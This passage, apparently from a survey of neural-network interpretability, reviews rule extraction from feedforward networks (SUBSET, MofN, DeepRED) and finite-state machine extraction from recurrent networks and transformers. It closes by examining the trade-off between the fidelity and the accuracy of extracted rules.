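The calculation in the table is essentially the SUBSET algorithm. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) adapted it from earlier methods by Saito and Nakano and by Fu, to compare with a new method. At each hidden and output unit, SUBSET searches for sets of positively weighted inputs that outweigh the bias. For each set, it then searches for sets of negatively weighted inputs that would cancel the surplus. Under the resulting rule, the unit is on if every input in the positive set is on and no cancelling set is completely on.

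The signs of the weights narrow the search. If activations can't be negative, an input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards switching on, so a rule never needs to require that input to be off. Craven calculates that this reduces the number of possible conjunctions of n inputs from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. For ten inputs, that means 1,024 conjunctions instead of 59,049. But the number still doubles with each additional input, and one of Towell and Shavlik's networks had 228 inputs.

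All the practical versions therefore cut the search short. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in a rule and still extracted over 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of sets that SUBSET could collect at each unit. This left about 300 rules per network, and these no longer matched the network exactly. Many of the rules differed only in which of several equally weighted inputs they listed, which gave Towell and Shavlik the idea for their MofN method.

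### The six steps of MofN

MofN treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so it can count them instead of listing their combinations. It processes the hidden and output units as follows.

1. **Cluster the weights.** Each weight starts as its own cluster. MofN keeps merging the two closest clusters until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. **Average them.** Every weight takes the average value of its cluster.
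3. **Drop clusters that make no difference.** MofN first removes clusters that could never change whether the unit is on, then runs the training examples to look for others.
4. **Retrain the biases.** The weights stay fixed while training adjusts the biases. MofN also makes the transfer function steeper, so that the units act more like switches.
5. **Write the rules.** Each unit becomes a rule with a weighted sum and a threshold.
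6. **Simplify.** Where possible, MofN replaces the weighted sum with m-of-n conditions.

In Towell and Shavlik's illustration, a unit has seven incoming weights in two clusters, four averaging 1.1 and three averaging 6.1. Suppose its bias is −11. One large weight and all four small ones sum to only 10.5, which is too little to activate the unit, while two large weights alone sum to 12.2, which is enough. Because the small weights never change whether the unit activates, MofN drops them and produces a 2-of-3 rule.

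When two clusters both matter, the last step can split one sum into several rules. Take a unit that switches on when

5.1 × (number of B, C, D, E that are on) + 3.5 × (number of X, Y, Z that are on) > 10

MofN rewrites this sum as three alternatives: two of the first group, one of the first group and two of the second, or all three of the second. If the rewrite would need more than five rules, MofN leaves the sum as it is.

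The check with training examples in step 3 is an early form of ablation, which researchers now use on language models. MofN runs each example, sets the input from one cluster at a time to zero, and deletes any cluster whose removal never switches the unit. The check measures the effect on one unit, not on the network's final answer, and it can miss inputs that can substitute for each other. For example, a unit might have a bias of −2, a weight of 5 on "fever" and a weight of 3 on "temperature above 38", with the two features agreeing in every training example. Zeroing either one leaves the unit on whenever the patient has a fever. As Towell and Shavlik describe the check, MofN would therefore delete both clusters.

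Towell and Shavlik wrote that the rules from step 5 "exactly re-express the network". But by then the network has fewer connections, averaged weights, new biases and steeper units. The rules are exact for this altered network, which doesn't show how well they describe the original.

### Two assumptions about units

Towell and Shavlik assumed that every unit in a trained network is nearly on or nearly off. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list a similar assumption for weight-based methods in general. Under this assumption, each connection carries either its full weight or nothing, so one can reason from the weights alone.

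The rules can go wrong if a unit's activation lies between off and on. Suppose x2 in Craven's example were a hidden unit with an activation of 0.7, which rounds up to "on". With x1 on, x3 off and x5 off, the extracted rule predicts that the unit it describes switches on. But that unit's total is 6 + 0.7 × 4 − 9 = −0.2, so it stays off. Craven notes that trained hidden units often use intermediate values. Trieu and Son's *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) gives a small example of a network trained to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, with activations that can range from −1 to 1. For the four possible inputs, one unit in the last hidden layer has the values −0.44, −0.37, −0.23 and 0.52, none of them close to −1 or 1.

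Towell and Shavlik also assumed that training leaves the meaning of each unit largely unchanged. The rules can predict correctly even if this assumption is false, but the names they use for the units depend on it. A rule for hidden unit 7 may be accurate even if nobody knows what the unit stands for, but a long list of such rules is hard to understand.

The names come from KBANN, a program that builds a network from if-then rules written by people. KBANN creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules. It gives the connections that encode the rules large weights, about 4 or −4, and adds other connections with weights near zero, which training can strengthen. In the biologists' rules, for example, a promoter needs suitable DNA at two sites, roughly 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene. KBANN therefore creates a "minus-10" unit and a "minus-35" unit, and MofN uses the same names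 for the rules it extracts after training.

Stable meanings are plausible with this start because each named unit has a meaning before training, and training changes the weights in small steps. The weights also start clustered, which suits MofN. Towell and Shavlik inspected trained networks and found that meanings were usually stable. But they warned that if the initial rules lack a concept the task requires, training adapts existing units to represent it. A unit may then keep the name "minus-10" after it has come to respond to something else, and none of MofN's six steps tests for this.

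Both assumptions may fail in a distributed representation, where a concept is a pattern of activation over many units and each unit takes part in several concepts. A unit then has no single meaning for training to preserve, and rounding activations can destroy information carried by their exact levels. Sawant and Krejčí describe the same difficulty in language models, where one neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A rule could correctly describe when such a neuron switches on without helping us understand the neuron.

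### Accuracy on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested SUBSET and MofN on two tasks for which biologists had written approximate rules. The promoter data consisted of 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters. The splice-junction task, for which they used 1,000 examples, was to find the boundaries between the stretches of DNA that cells keep and those they cut out when making a protein. The biologists' rules were too strict. They matched none of the promoters, so they were right on only half of the promoter data, and they were right on 61% of the splice-junction examples.

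On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than those from SUBSET, C4.5 and two programs that also used the biologists' rules. The accuracy of MofN's rules did not differ significantly from the network's. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5 and the networks did not differ significantly, while SUBSET did much worse. This result is a weaker argument for extraction, since C4.5 did as well without a network.

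SUBSET produced 322 promoter rules with 1,582 conditions in total, and 364 splice-junction rules with 1,072 conditions. For MofN, Towell and Shavlik printed a set of only nine promoter rules, extracted from a network of about 3,000 connections. One rule requires at least three of five listed nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) at the minus-35 site. But five of the nine rules still contain numerical weights, because MofN couldn't reduce those rules to simple counts.

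The biologists had also included conditions on the twist of the DNA, which the extracted promoter rules left out. This is more directly evidence that the network could work without those conditions, though Towell and Shavlik treated it as evidence about biology.

MofN's splice-junction rules were slightly more accurate than the networks themselves, though not significantly so. Towell and Shavlik attributed this to overfitting, explaining that the networks had learned accidental patterns in the training data and that MofN removed the weak connections that carried them. In earlier tests the promoter rules had also been more accurate than their networks, but this advantage disappeared once Towell and Shavlik trained the networks in a way that reduced overfitting. Removing the weak connections helps produce good rules, but it makes the rules a less faithful account of how the network reaches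 its answers, because those connections were affecting the answers. The rules agreed with the networks on most training examples, but on few of those that the networks got wrong.

Craven later applied MofN to ordinary networks, built without expert rules. He added a term to the training objective to pull weights into clusters. On promoters, the extracted rules were 88.9% accurate, against 92.1% for the networks. On a task from NETtalk, a data set about pronouncing English, they were 83.0% accurate, against 87.0%. There were only about 8 rules for promoters and 18 for NETtalk, but they averaged about 15 and 38 conditions respectively, and they referred to hidden units that had no names.

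TREPAN, which uses only a network's outputs, had higher fidelity than MofN to the same promoter networks (91.7% against 89.3%) and about the same fidelity on NETtalk. Access to the weights therefore didn't make MofN's rules better at predicting the networks. It could add a rule for each hidden unit, but Craven did not test those rules separately.

### Recovering a known rule

The DNA experiments had no correct set of rules to compare with the extracted ones, so Towell and Shavlik turned to the MONKS problems. These are artificial tasks about 432 imaginary figures, each described by six features such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first problem, a figure belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red.

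Towell and Shavlik made five damaged versions of this rule by deleting, adding, swapping or negating conditions. They built a KBANN network from each version and trained it on correctly labelled examples. They kept enlarging the training set until the network, SUBSET's rules and MofN's rules all classified every figure correctly, or they ran out of figures. MofN recovered the original rules for four of the five versions. For the fifth, its rules included several useless conditions, and SUBSET failed altogether, although the network had learned the task.

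The second problem asks whether exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this as plain conjunctions takes 15 rules with six conditions each, but it takes only two m-of-n conditions: "at least two hold" and the negation of "at least three hold." Seven of the fifteen damaged versions produced networks that could not learn even their training data. Whenever MofN extracted rules that solved the problem, they were the correct rules.

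These trials show that MofN can find the right rule and not merely one that scores well on a sample. But Towell and Shavlik knew in advance only the rule that produced the labels, not the trained network's mechanism, and P and Q show that networks can produce the same labels in different ways. These networks probably followed the rule, since KBANN had started them from something close to it, but Towell and Shavlik didn't intervene on the trained units to check.

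One of Towell and Shavlik's results suggests a gap between the rules and the network. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, MofN's rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify all 432 figures correctly, so at some training set sizes the rules were perfect while the network still made mistakes. Towell and Shavlik traced these mistakes to accidental effects of weak connections, which MofN deletes. The extracted rules therefore described the task correctly but left out connections that affected the network's answers.

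### Several hidden layers

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended extraction from hidden units to networks with several hidden layers. The method works backward from the output. It runs the training examples through the network, records every activation, and uses C4.5 to fit a tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Suppose this tree contains the test "h2 is above 0.5". DeepRED labels each example by whether it passes that test, then fits a new tree that predicts the label from the layer before. It repeats this for every test until it reaches the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into one another to produce a single set of rules from inputs to answer.

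This procedure doesn't need units to be on or off, because C4.5 can place a threshold anywhere and use several for the same unit. But the last step, substitution, removes the rules between neighbouring layers, which are the part that could describe a mechanism. It could leave P and Q with the same two rules, "x1 on and x2 off" and "x2 on and x1 off", even though their rules between neighbouring layers differ.

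The older literature groups DeepRED with the weight-based methods, but DeepRED fits its trees to recorded activations and doesn't use the weights. Its rules can therefore include a unit that predicts the next layer without influencing it. In the version of P with spare units, all four hidden units are equally good first tests for predicting the answer. The tree could test one spare unit and then the other, which would give Q's formula as the explanation of P.

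Extracted rules can also leave out hidden units that feed the output. Trieu and Son's small network has two such units in its last hidden layer, but a single threshold of about −0.37 on one of them predicts every answer, so the extracted rule omits the other. The network might still give different answers if the omitted unit were held at zero. Their system, xDNN(ASP), builds rules much as DeepRED does but keeps the hidden units in the final program, so a reader can at least see which ones the rules use.

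Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks. About 46% of the runs exceeded the limit of 24 hours or 10,000 megabytes of memory. On handwritten digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished. On one artificial task, DeepRED's best rules beat those from a query-based baseline that fitted C4.5 to the network's answers, but on another the baseline was much better in both size and fidelity.

DeepRED's clearest success was on a parity network, which detects whether an odd number of eight inputs are on. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on all the others, where the baseline did no better than chance. This worked because the network computes the parity of small groups of inputs and then combines the results. To learn the rule for a unit that handles one pair, DeepRED needs examples of the pair's four states, not every combination with the other six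 inputs. The merged result was still unreadable, with 128 rules of eight conditions each.

However, Zilke and colleagues had built the parity network by hand. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, confirmed that DeepRED's intermediate rules reproduce that network's features exactly. But when they trained networks with the same numbers of units in the usual way, most of the logic in the extracted rules lay between the inputs and the first hidden layer, the rules there overfitted the examples, and accuracy on new inputs never rose above 50%.

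González and colleagues then tested twenty Boolean functions, using networks that had learned each one perfectly. For networks trained in the usual way, DeepRED's rules were not significantly more accurate on unseen inputs than trees that C4.5 fitted directly from inputs to answers. Retraining the networks to use as few connections as possible before extraction made the rules much simpler. It also made them more accurate than C4.5's trees when half or fewer of the possible inputs were available for extraction, though parity remained unsolved.

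The same experiments tested the on-or-off assumption. For networks without retraining, one threshold in the middle of each unit's range did about as well as several, at least in the runs that finished. After connections were removed, it did clearly worse. The remaining units carried more of the computation, and their activations were spread more evenly over the range. González and colleagues could correct this by also training units towards the extremes, but then they could remove fewer connections. As with MofN, the simpler rules describe the retrained network, so they apply to the network in use only if the retrained version replaces the original.

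### Networks that are formulas

A recent approach avoids rounding by training a network whose units are logical operations from the outset. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 gives the logic's "and", and a bias of 0 gives its "or":

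x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

If x is 0.6 and y is 0.7, the "and" unit outputs 0.3 and the "or" unit outputs 1. A weight of −1, with a suitable bias, expresses "not". Intermediate activations are no longer a problem, because they are truth values in this logic. If every unit fits one of these patterns, one can read the formula from the network, and its parts are the steps the network computes.

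Training then becomes the difficult part, because it must push the weights to −1, 0 or 1. Leandro compared three ways of doing this on six data sets. One always reached whole-number weights and had the best overall accuracy, while another was quick on structured problems but didn't always reach them. Even with whole-number weights, a unit's weights and bias may match no single operation. If splitting the unit into smaller ones doesn't give an exact formula, Leandro's procedure substitutes the closest one, and the description becomes approximate again.

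On the third MONKS problem, Leandro extracted an exact formula that places a figure in the class when neither of two conditions holds, one on body shape and one on jacket colour. It classified 97.2% of cases correctly. Leandro writes that it captures the true rule, but the rule that defines this problem also admits any figure with a green jacket and a sword. This adds 12 of the 432 figures to the class, or 2.8%, which would account for all of the formula's errors.

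## Finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks

The networks so far take in a whole case at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a state vector, which is the list of its hidden units' current activations. At each step it computes a new vector from the old one and the next symbol:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After the last symbol, an output unit uses the vector to accept or reject the whole string.

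A finite-state machine can do the same job with a short list of states. It begins in a start state, and each symbol sends it along a transition to the next state. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, a machine with the states "even" and "odd" can decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. A 1 moves it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is. P and Q perform this task for strings of two symbols.

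In automata theory, two states count as the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible continuation. The odd-or-even machine can be in the same state after "1" and after "111", because the right answers will match whatever symbols follow. Marzouk (2020) explains in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that, as a result, every language (set of accepted strings) that some finite-state machine recognises has a single smallest machine.

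### Dividing the state space into cells

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted finite-state machines by dividing the space of the network's state vectors into cells, each of which is a possible state of the machine. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes how the method divides each unit's range from 0 to 1 into q equal intervals, so that a network with N units has qᴺ cells.

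The search starts from the network's initial vector, feeds in each symbol and checks which cell the new vector falls into. If the search has not reached that cell before, the cell becomes a new state. Either way, the search records a transition to it. The first vector to reach a cell stands for the whole cell. The search ends when every state has a transition for every symbol, and a standard algorithm then reduces the result to the smallest equivalent machine.

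In Omlin and Giles's worked example, a network has two units and q is 3. The search visits six of the nine cells, and the resulting machine accepts exactly the strings that don't contain three 0s in a row. They hypothesized that the vectors of a well-trained network form clusters, and that these clusters correspond to the states of a machine the network has learned.

The final reduction makes the machine readable, but it can erase differences in mechanism. Suppose two networks both accept strings with an odd number of 1s. One tracks only whether the number is odd or even, while the other counts the 1s in a cycle of four (0, 1, 2, 3, then 0 again) and accepts at 1 and 3. The search could find two states in the first and four in the second, but reduction would merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, leaving the same two-state machine for both.

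### Machines that outperform their networks

Giles and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated ten-state machine that they had not looked at. They trained networks with six or ten units on 1,000 labelled strings, and three of four runs succeeded. Different values of q gave different machines, many with over 100 states. But a six-unit and a ten-unit network both gave the same ten-state machine, so they correctly guessed that it was the original. The networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 test strings, usually under 1%, while the extracted machine classified them all correctly.

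Omlin and Giles repeated this on a larger scale, training 25 eight-unit networks on each of several training sets. They extracted machines with q from 2 to 10 and kept those that classified every training string correctly. One network gave different machines for q = 3, 6 and 8, and all three met this criterion. The table gives the average errors after training on 1,000 strings.

| Length of test strings | Networks | Smallest machine that passed | Other machines that passed |
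|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

These errors are measured against the original grammar, not the network. Each string has only two possible answers, so the figures imply that the smallest machines disagreed with their networks on about 4.6% of the longest strings. The larger machines could have disagreed with theirs on anywhere from 0.2% to 9%, so some of them may have described their networks better. Choosing the smallest machine worked well for recovering the grammar, but Omlin and Giles did not show that it worked well for describing the network. MofN's rules for the MONKS problems had the same weakness.

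### Nearby vectors that drift apart

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1993) argued that machines extracted in this way can be illusions. His first argument is that the vectors in one cell may not meet the definition of a state, because being close together does not guarantee that they will lead to the same outputs later. Some systems are sensitive to initial conditions, meaning small differences between their states grow exponentially.

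In one of Kolen's examples, a number x lies between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. The output is A if x is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.30 | 0.30 (A) | 0.60 (B) | 0.20 (A) | 0.40 (B) | 0.80 (C) |
| Start at 0.32 | 0.32 (A) | 0.64 (B) | 0.28 (A) | 0.56 (B) | 0.12 (A) |

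The two starting values share a cell and give the same outputs for three more steps, then differ, so by the definition they were never the same state. Smaller cells only postpone the difference. In this system, making the cells a thousand times narrower delays it by about ten steps.

Kolen showed that a recurrent network can behave like this too. In a network with three state units, he followed a thousand vectors that started within 0.01 of one point. They gave the same output at first, but by the seventh step some gave A and others gave B. After fifty steps they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. To an observer who sees only cells, the network's next state seems random, although the network is deterministic. The search that Giles and colleagues used would miss this apparent randomness, because it follows only the first vector to reach each cell.

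### One rotating point, two kinds of grammar

Kolen's second argument concerns a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is to the right of a dividing line and "l" if it is to the left. Each turn produces a "sentence", a run of r's followed by a run of l's. At a fixed speed the two runs differ in length by at most one, and the wheel produces at most three different sentences.

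Kolen then collected the sentences from wheels of every speed. Recognising this language requires checking that the two runs nearly match, however long they are. No finite-state machine can do that, because it would need a separate state for every possible count. A context-free grammar, which is one level more powerful, can describe the language.

If the observer divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, the sentences have three runs of nearly equal length. A context-free grammar can't compare three unlimited counts, so the language needs a more powerful context-sensitive grammar. The wheels have not changed, so the difference in complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions.

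The wheel example proves that a partition can create the structure an observer finds, but it has less bearing on trained networks. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three sentences with two regions and seven with three. A finite-state machine can recognise any finite list, so the more complex grammars describe the collection of wheels, not any single wheel. A wheel also has no output, whereas a trained network has a unit that accepts or rejects strings. A poor partition can misrepresent the network's internal states, but it can't change which strings the network accepts.

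Some recurrent networks do have stable states, so neither argument shows that every extracted machine is an illusion. Omlin and Giles proved in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* that one can build any finite-state machine into a recurrent network with smooth units so that the two agree on strings of any length, provided the weights are large enough to hold each unit near one of two stable values. They built a 100-state machine into a network of 101 units, and with strong enough weights the network classified 1,000 random strings of length 1,000 without error. They also noted that the states of trained networks can become unstable on long strings, so a trained network has to be tested to find out whether its states are stable.

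Kolen conceded that the objection does not apply when someone uses the network only to design a finite-state machine and then throws the network away. The work of Giles and colleagues on an unknown grammar fits that description well. Kolen also pointed out that people who wanted such a machine already had efficient algorithms for learning one, and cited Dana Angluin's from 1987.

### Searching for counterexamples

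Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied Angluin's L* algorithm to the network itself. L* learns a machine from a teacher that answers membership and equivalence queries. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string is in the language. For an equivalence query, it says whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, gives a counterexample, a string on which the machine is wrong.

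L* assigns two prefixes to different states only when it finds an ending that makes the network accept one and reject the other. This follows the definition of a state that Kolen insisted on. Suppose the network accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. It rejects the empty string and accepts "1", so L* assigns them to different states. The network also rejects "0" and "11" and accepts "10", so L* groups "0" and "11" with the empty string and "10" with "1". L* now has a transition for each state and symbol, and it proposes the two-state machine.

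Running a string through the network answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are much harder, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second machine, built from cells in the network's state space. It starts with a single cell. They explore the two machines in parallel until two strings lead to the same cell but to different states in L*'s machine. Some ending must separate those two states, so they add it to both strings and run the results through the network. There are two possible outcomes:

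- The network's answer contradicts L*'s machine. The string is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.
- The network gives different answers for the two strings, as L*'s machine predicts. The cell contains vectors that behave differently, so the algorithm splits it.

The second outcome is the problem Kolen described, and here it triggers a correction. The first split deliberately creates many cells, and each later split adds only one. Every state in L*'s machine reflects a difference observed in the network's answers.

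The procedure does not guarantee that the extracted machine is equivalent to the network. The two machines can agree while both differ from the network. In practice, Weiss and colleagues often stopped at a time limit and kept L*'s latest proposal. In one case the algorithm accepted a two-state machine for a network trained on a five-state language, and the machine matched the network poorly.

The method usually worked well for small languages. Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct machine for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on random languages that need five or ten states, and extraction finished with exactly the right machine for 36 of them. They also tried the older method of dividing each unit's range in two, which gives 2⁵⁰ cells for a network with 50 state values. That search did not finish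 in 1,000 seconds.

### Perfect scores on the wrong language

More surprising results came from networks that seemed to have learned their task perfectly. Weiss and colleagues trained three networks on the languages below, and each network correctly classified every string in its training set (20,000 or 40,000 strings) and its test set (2,000 strings). They stopped each extraction after 400 seconds.

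| Intended language | Example of a string the network wrongly accepts | Last machine obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 25.net | 134 states |
| 1s, then 2s, and so on up to 5s, with letters anywhere between | aca11 | 118 states |
| Lists of items in square brackets, separated by commas | an opening bracket, one item and two commas | 441 states |

In the counting task, L* produced the correct machine for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. A researcher who checked it only against the training and test strings would have found that it matched the network perfectly. About 85 seconds later, the search found that the network accepts "aca11", which is outside the intended language because it has no 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the machine did not match the network. The final 118-state machine matched the network on all the training strings and on over 99.9% of random samples, but it is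 much harder to read than the first.

The method broke down on the email network, where the 134-state machine it extracted did little better than chance on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small machine could represent what the network had learned. Their search found the counterexample "25.net" in 1.6 seconds, whereas random sampling found none in 400 seconds beyond the one they had supplied.

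They also trained two networks on strings with balanced parentheses. No finite-state machine recognises this language, because nesting can be arbitrarily deep. L* produced a series of machines, each correct to one more level of nesting than the last, and reached depth eight. When random sampling replaced the search, L* reached only depth two for one network and three for the other. The search then found an unbalanced string that the first network accepts, so this network had not learned the intended language either.

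If extraction produces ever larger machines, a finite-state machine may be the wrong kind of description. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, noted that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite-state machine recognises. Weiss (2021) lists later methods that extract context-free grammars instead.

Weiss and colleagues use the network's vectors only to find counterexamples. A correct machine depends only on the network's answers, as TREPAN's trees do, but we could still learn something from it about the inside of a recurrent network. If two strings lead to different states in the smallest correct machine, then adding some sequence of symbols to both makes the network answer differently. The network's later answers depend only on its current vector and the symbols still to come, so the two strings must produce different vectors. A network that decides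 whether a count is odd or even must therefore represent the two cases differently, but it may do so by cycling through two internal states or four. The correspondence between vectors and the machine's states may also be very complicated, which matters because flexible enough maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

### Merging states

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, make the result depend more on the network's vectors. They start with a tree that has a state for each prefix of the sample strings, so "ab" and "abb" share a path up to "ab". The network labels each state as accepting or rejecting, and each state stores the vector the network produces for that prefix. They then merge states that have the same label and whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, which creates the loops that let the machine handle new strings.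 Finally, they reduce the machine to its smallest form.

With 300 sample strings, the method recovered the correct machine for the first six Tomita grammars every time. On the seventh, it agreed with the network on 99.6% of test strings and found the exact machine in three of five runs. An older method based on clustering reached only 57% on that grammar. The result depends on how similar two vectors must be for their states to be merged. For the language of repeated "ab", a loose threshold merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold gave a correct machine with many redundant states, which the final reduction removed.

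Merrill and Tsilivis also compared the same network after 2 and after 20 rounds of training. It had perfect accuracy both times, but after the longer training they could recover the correct machine from far fewer strings. For most of the grammars, longer training also tended to lower the number of states left after merging and before the final reduction. Since the answers on the test strings had not changed, this is evidence of a change inside the network, possibly because continued training pushes the units towards their extreme values, where only a finite number of vectors remain.

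van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed states merging during training. They trained a recurrent network to decide between odd and even on strings of up to ten symbols and extracted a machine after each round. At first the machine was a tree that memorised the training strings. Then states merged until their number was finite, and the network began to classify much longer strings correctly, including strings of 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged belonged to strings that agree on every future output. Kolen's first argument has little force here, because vectors that have become identical can't drift apart.

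Other trained networks support Kolen's caution. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent networks that imitate a process with discrete, randomly changing states. The networks' activity moved continuously along orbits sustained by noise, so a list of states would describe the imitated process better than it would describe the networks' mechanism.

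### State machines in transformers

Most language models are transformers, which can look back at all the earlier symbols without having to compress them into one state vector. Researchers have still probed their activations for machine states. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports results for transformers trained on three small languages. They learned two of the languages perfectly. On the third, they reached at most 98.3% accuracy, and the activations for different states were mixed together.

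*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports an implicit finite-state machine in transformers that write out intermediate steps, with a distinct set of neurons for each state. These transformers tolerated noise and skipped steps but performed poorly on much longer sequences. A real finite-state machine works on sequences of any length, so the description holds only over a limited range.

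In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states. The process moves between states at random, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. He grouped the transformer's activations into four clusters, treated the clusters as states, and compared the transitions between them with the process's true transitions. He then did the same with an untrained transformer, a control that the older work on recurrent networks lacked. In the table, lower numbers mean a closer match.

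| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols revealed the state clearly, the extracted transitions looked convincing compared with the shuffled control, but an untrained network gave nearly the same ones. The structure came from the input and the network's design, so it was not evidence that the transformer had learned a state machine. Training clearly improved the match only in the middle case, where the symbols revealed the state less clearly.

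Abdullah X also intervened by replacing the activation at one position in the sequence with the average for a chosen cluster. He then measured how far the output was from what the matching hidden state would produce. In the middle case, the distance fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the right cluster but was 0.394 with a wrong one, so the clusters affected the output roughly as the state machine predicts. When the symbols barely revealed the state, the right and wrong clusters gave almost the same distance (0.0223 and 0.0228), although the process generating the sequences still had four states.

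## What a fidelity score measures

Abdullah X could tell that some of his extracted state transitions meant little because an untrained transformer gave nearly the same ones. Most fidelity scores come without such a comparison. TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases, but any two classifiers that are usually right will agree most of the time, even if they have nothing else in common.

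### Four criteria

In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) explains that consistency is high if rules extracted after different training sessions give the same answers on the test examples. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

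None of the four criteria measures the steps a network takes to reach its answers. P's and Q's formulas have the same fidelity and accuracy whichever network they describe, and they are about equally long. Consistency also compares only answers, so it is a weaker test than Bastani and colleagues' count of matching tree nodes.

Fidelity and accuracy also conflict. Let N(x) be the network's answer to an input x, R(x) the rule's answer and h(x) the correct one. Over a test set X,

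fidelity = share of inputs x in X for which R(x) = N(x)

accuracy = share of inputs x in X for which R(x) = h(x)

Zhou considers a new test example that the network gets wrong. The extracted rule loses accuracy if it gives the network's answer and loses fidelity if it gives the correct one. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

When there are only two possible answers, we can work out how much a rule has to give up. Suppose the network's accuracy is a. On a case the network gets right, the rule can score on both measures. On a case the network gets wrong, it scores on exactly one. Therefore

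fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a

If a network is 90% accurate, a rule's fidelity and accuracy can add up to at most 190%. A rule with 100% fidelity is exactly 90% accurate, and a rule that is 96% accurate has at most 94% fidelity.

### Replacing a network or explaining it

An algorithm Zhou had published with colleagues gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and high accuracy and moderate fidelity in another. He concluded that the choice between fidelity and accuracy depends on what the rules are for, and that researchers had been confusing two goals.

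One goal of rule extraction is an accurate system that people can read. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks, because the network is only a tool for finding the rules, and he would drop fidelity from the criteria. Frosst and Hinton's soft trees and VIPER's controllers fit this description. The other goal is to understand a particular trained network, which Zhou calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. Here he would keep fidelity and drop accuracy.

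A rule that is more accurate than its network serves the first goal but is a bad sign for the second. If the rule is three percentage points more accurate, it is right where the network is wrong on at least 3% of the test cases. Zhou writes that such rules "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works". Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, adds that they may hide the network's limitations. Towell and Shavlik's splice-junction rules and Omlin and Giles's smallest state machines were both more accurate than their networks, so both are open to this objection.

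Bewley agrees with Zhou that compromising between the two goals makes no sense, and criticises researchers who optimise a rule for one measure and then judge it by another. Reporting both measures is still useful because, together with the network's accuracy, they can show how many of the network's mistakes a rule repeats.

### Agreement on the network's mistakes

Towell and Shavlik counted how often the rules they extracted from their DNA networks agreed with the networks overall, when the networks were right, and when the networks were wrong.

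| Task | Method | Overall | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

MofN, which replaces groups of similar weights with counts, has the better overall scores but repeats fewer of the network's mistakes. In 69% of the cases where the network misclassified a splice junction, MofN's rules give a different answer from the network's, so they can't explain the error.

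The overall score barely reflects this because the network's mistakes are rare. For 93% to be the weighted average of 95% and 31%, the network must have been wrong on about 3% of the examples (between 2% and 5%, allowing for rounding). If the rules had repeated every mistake, overall agreement would have risen by only about two points.

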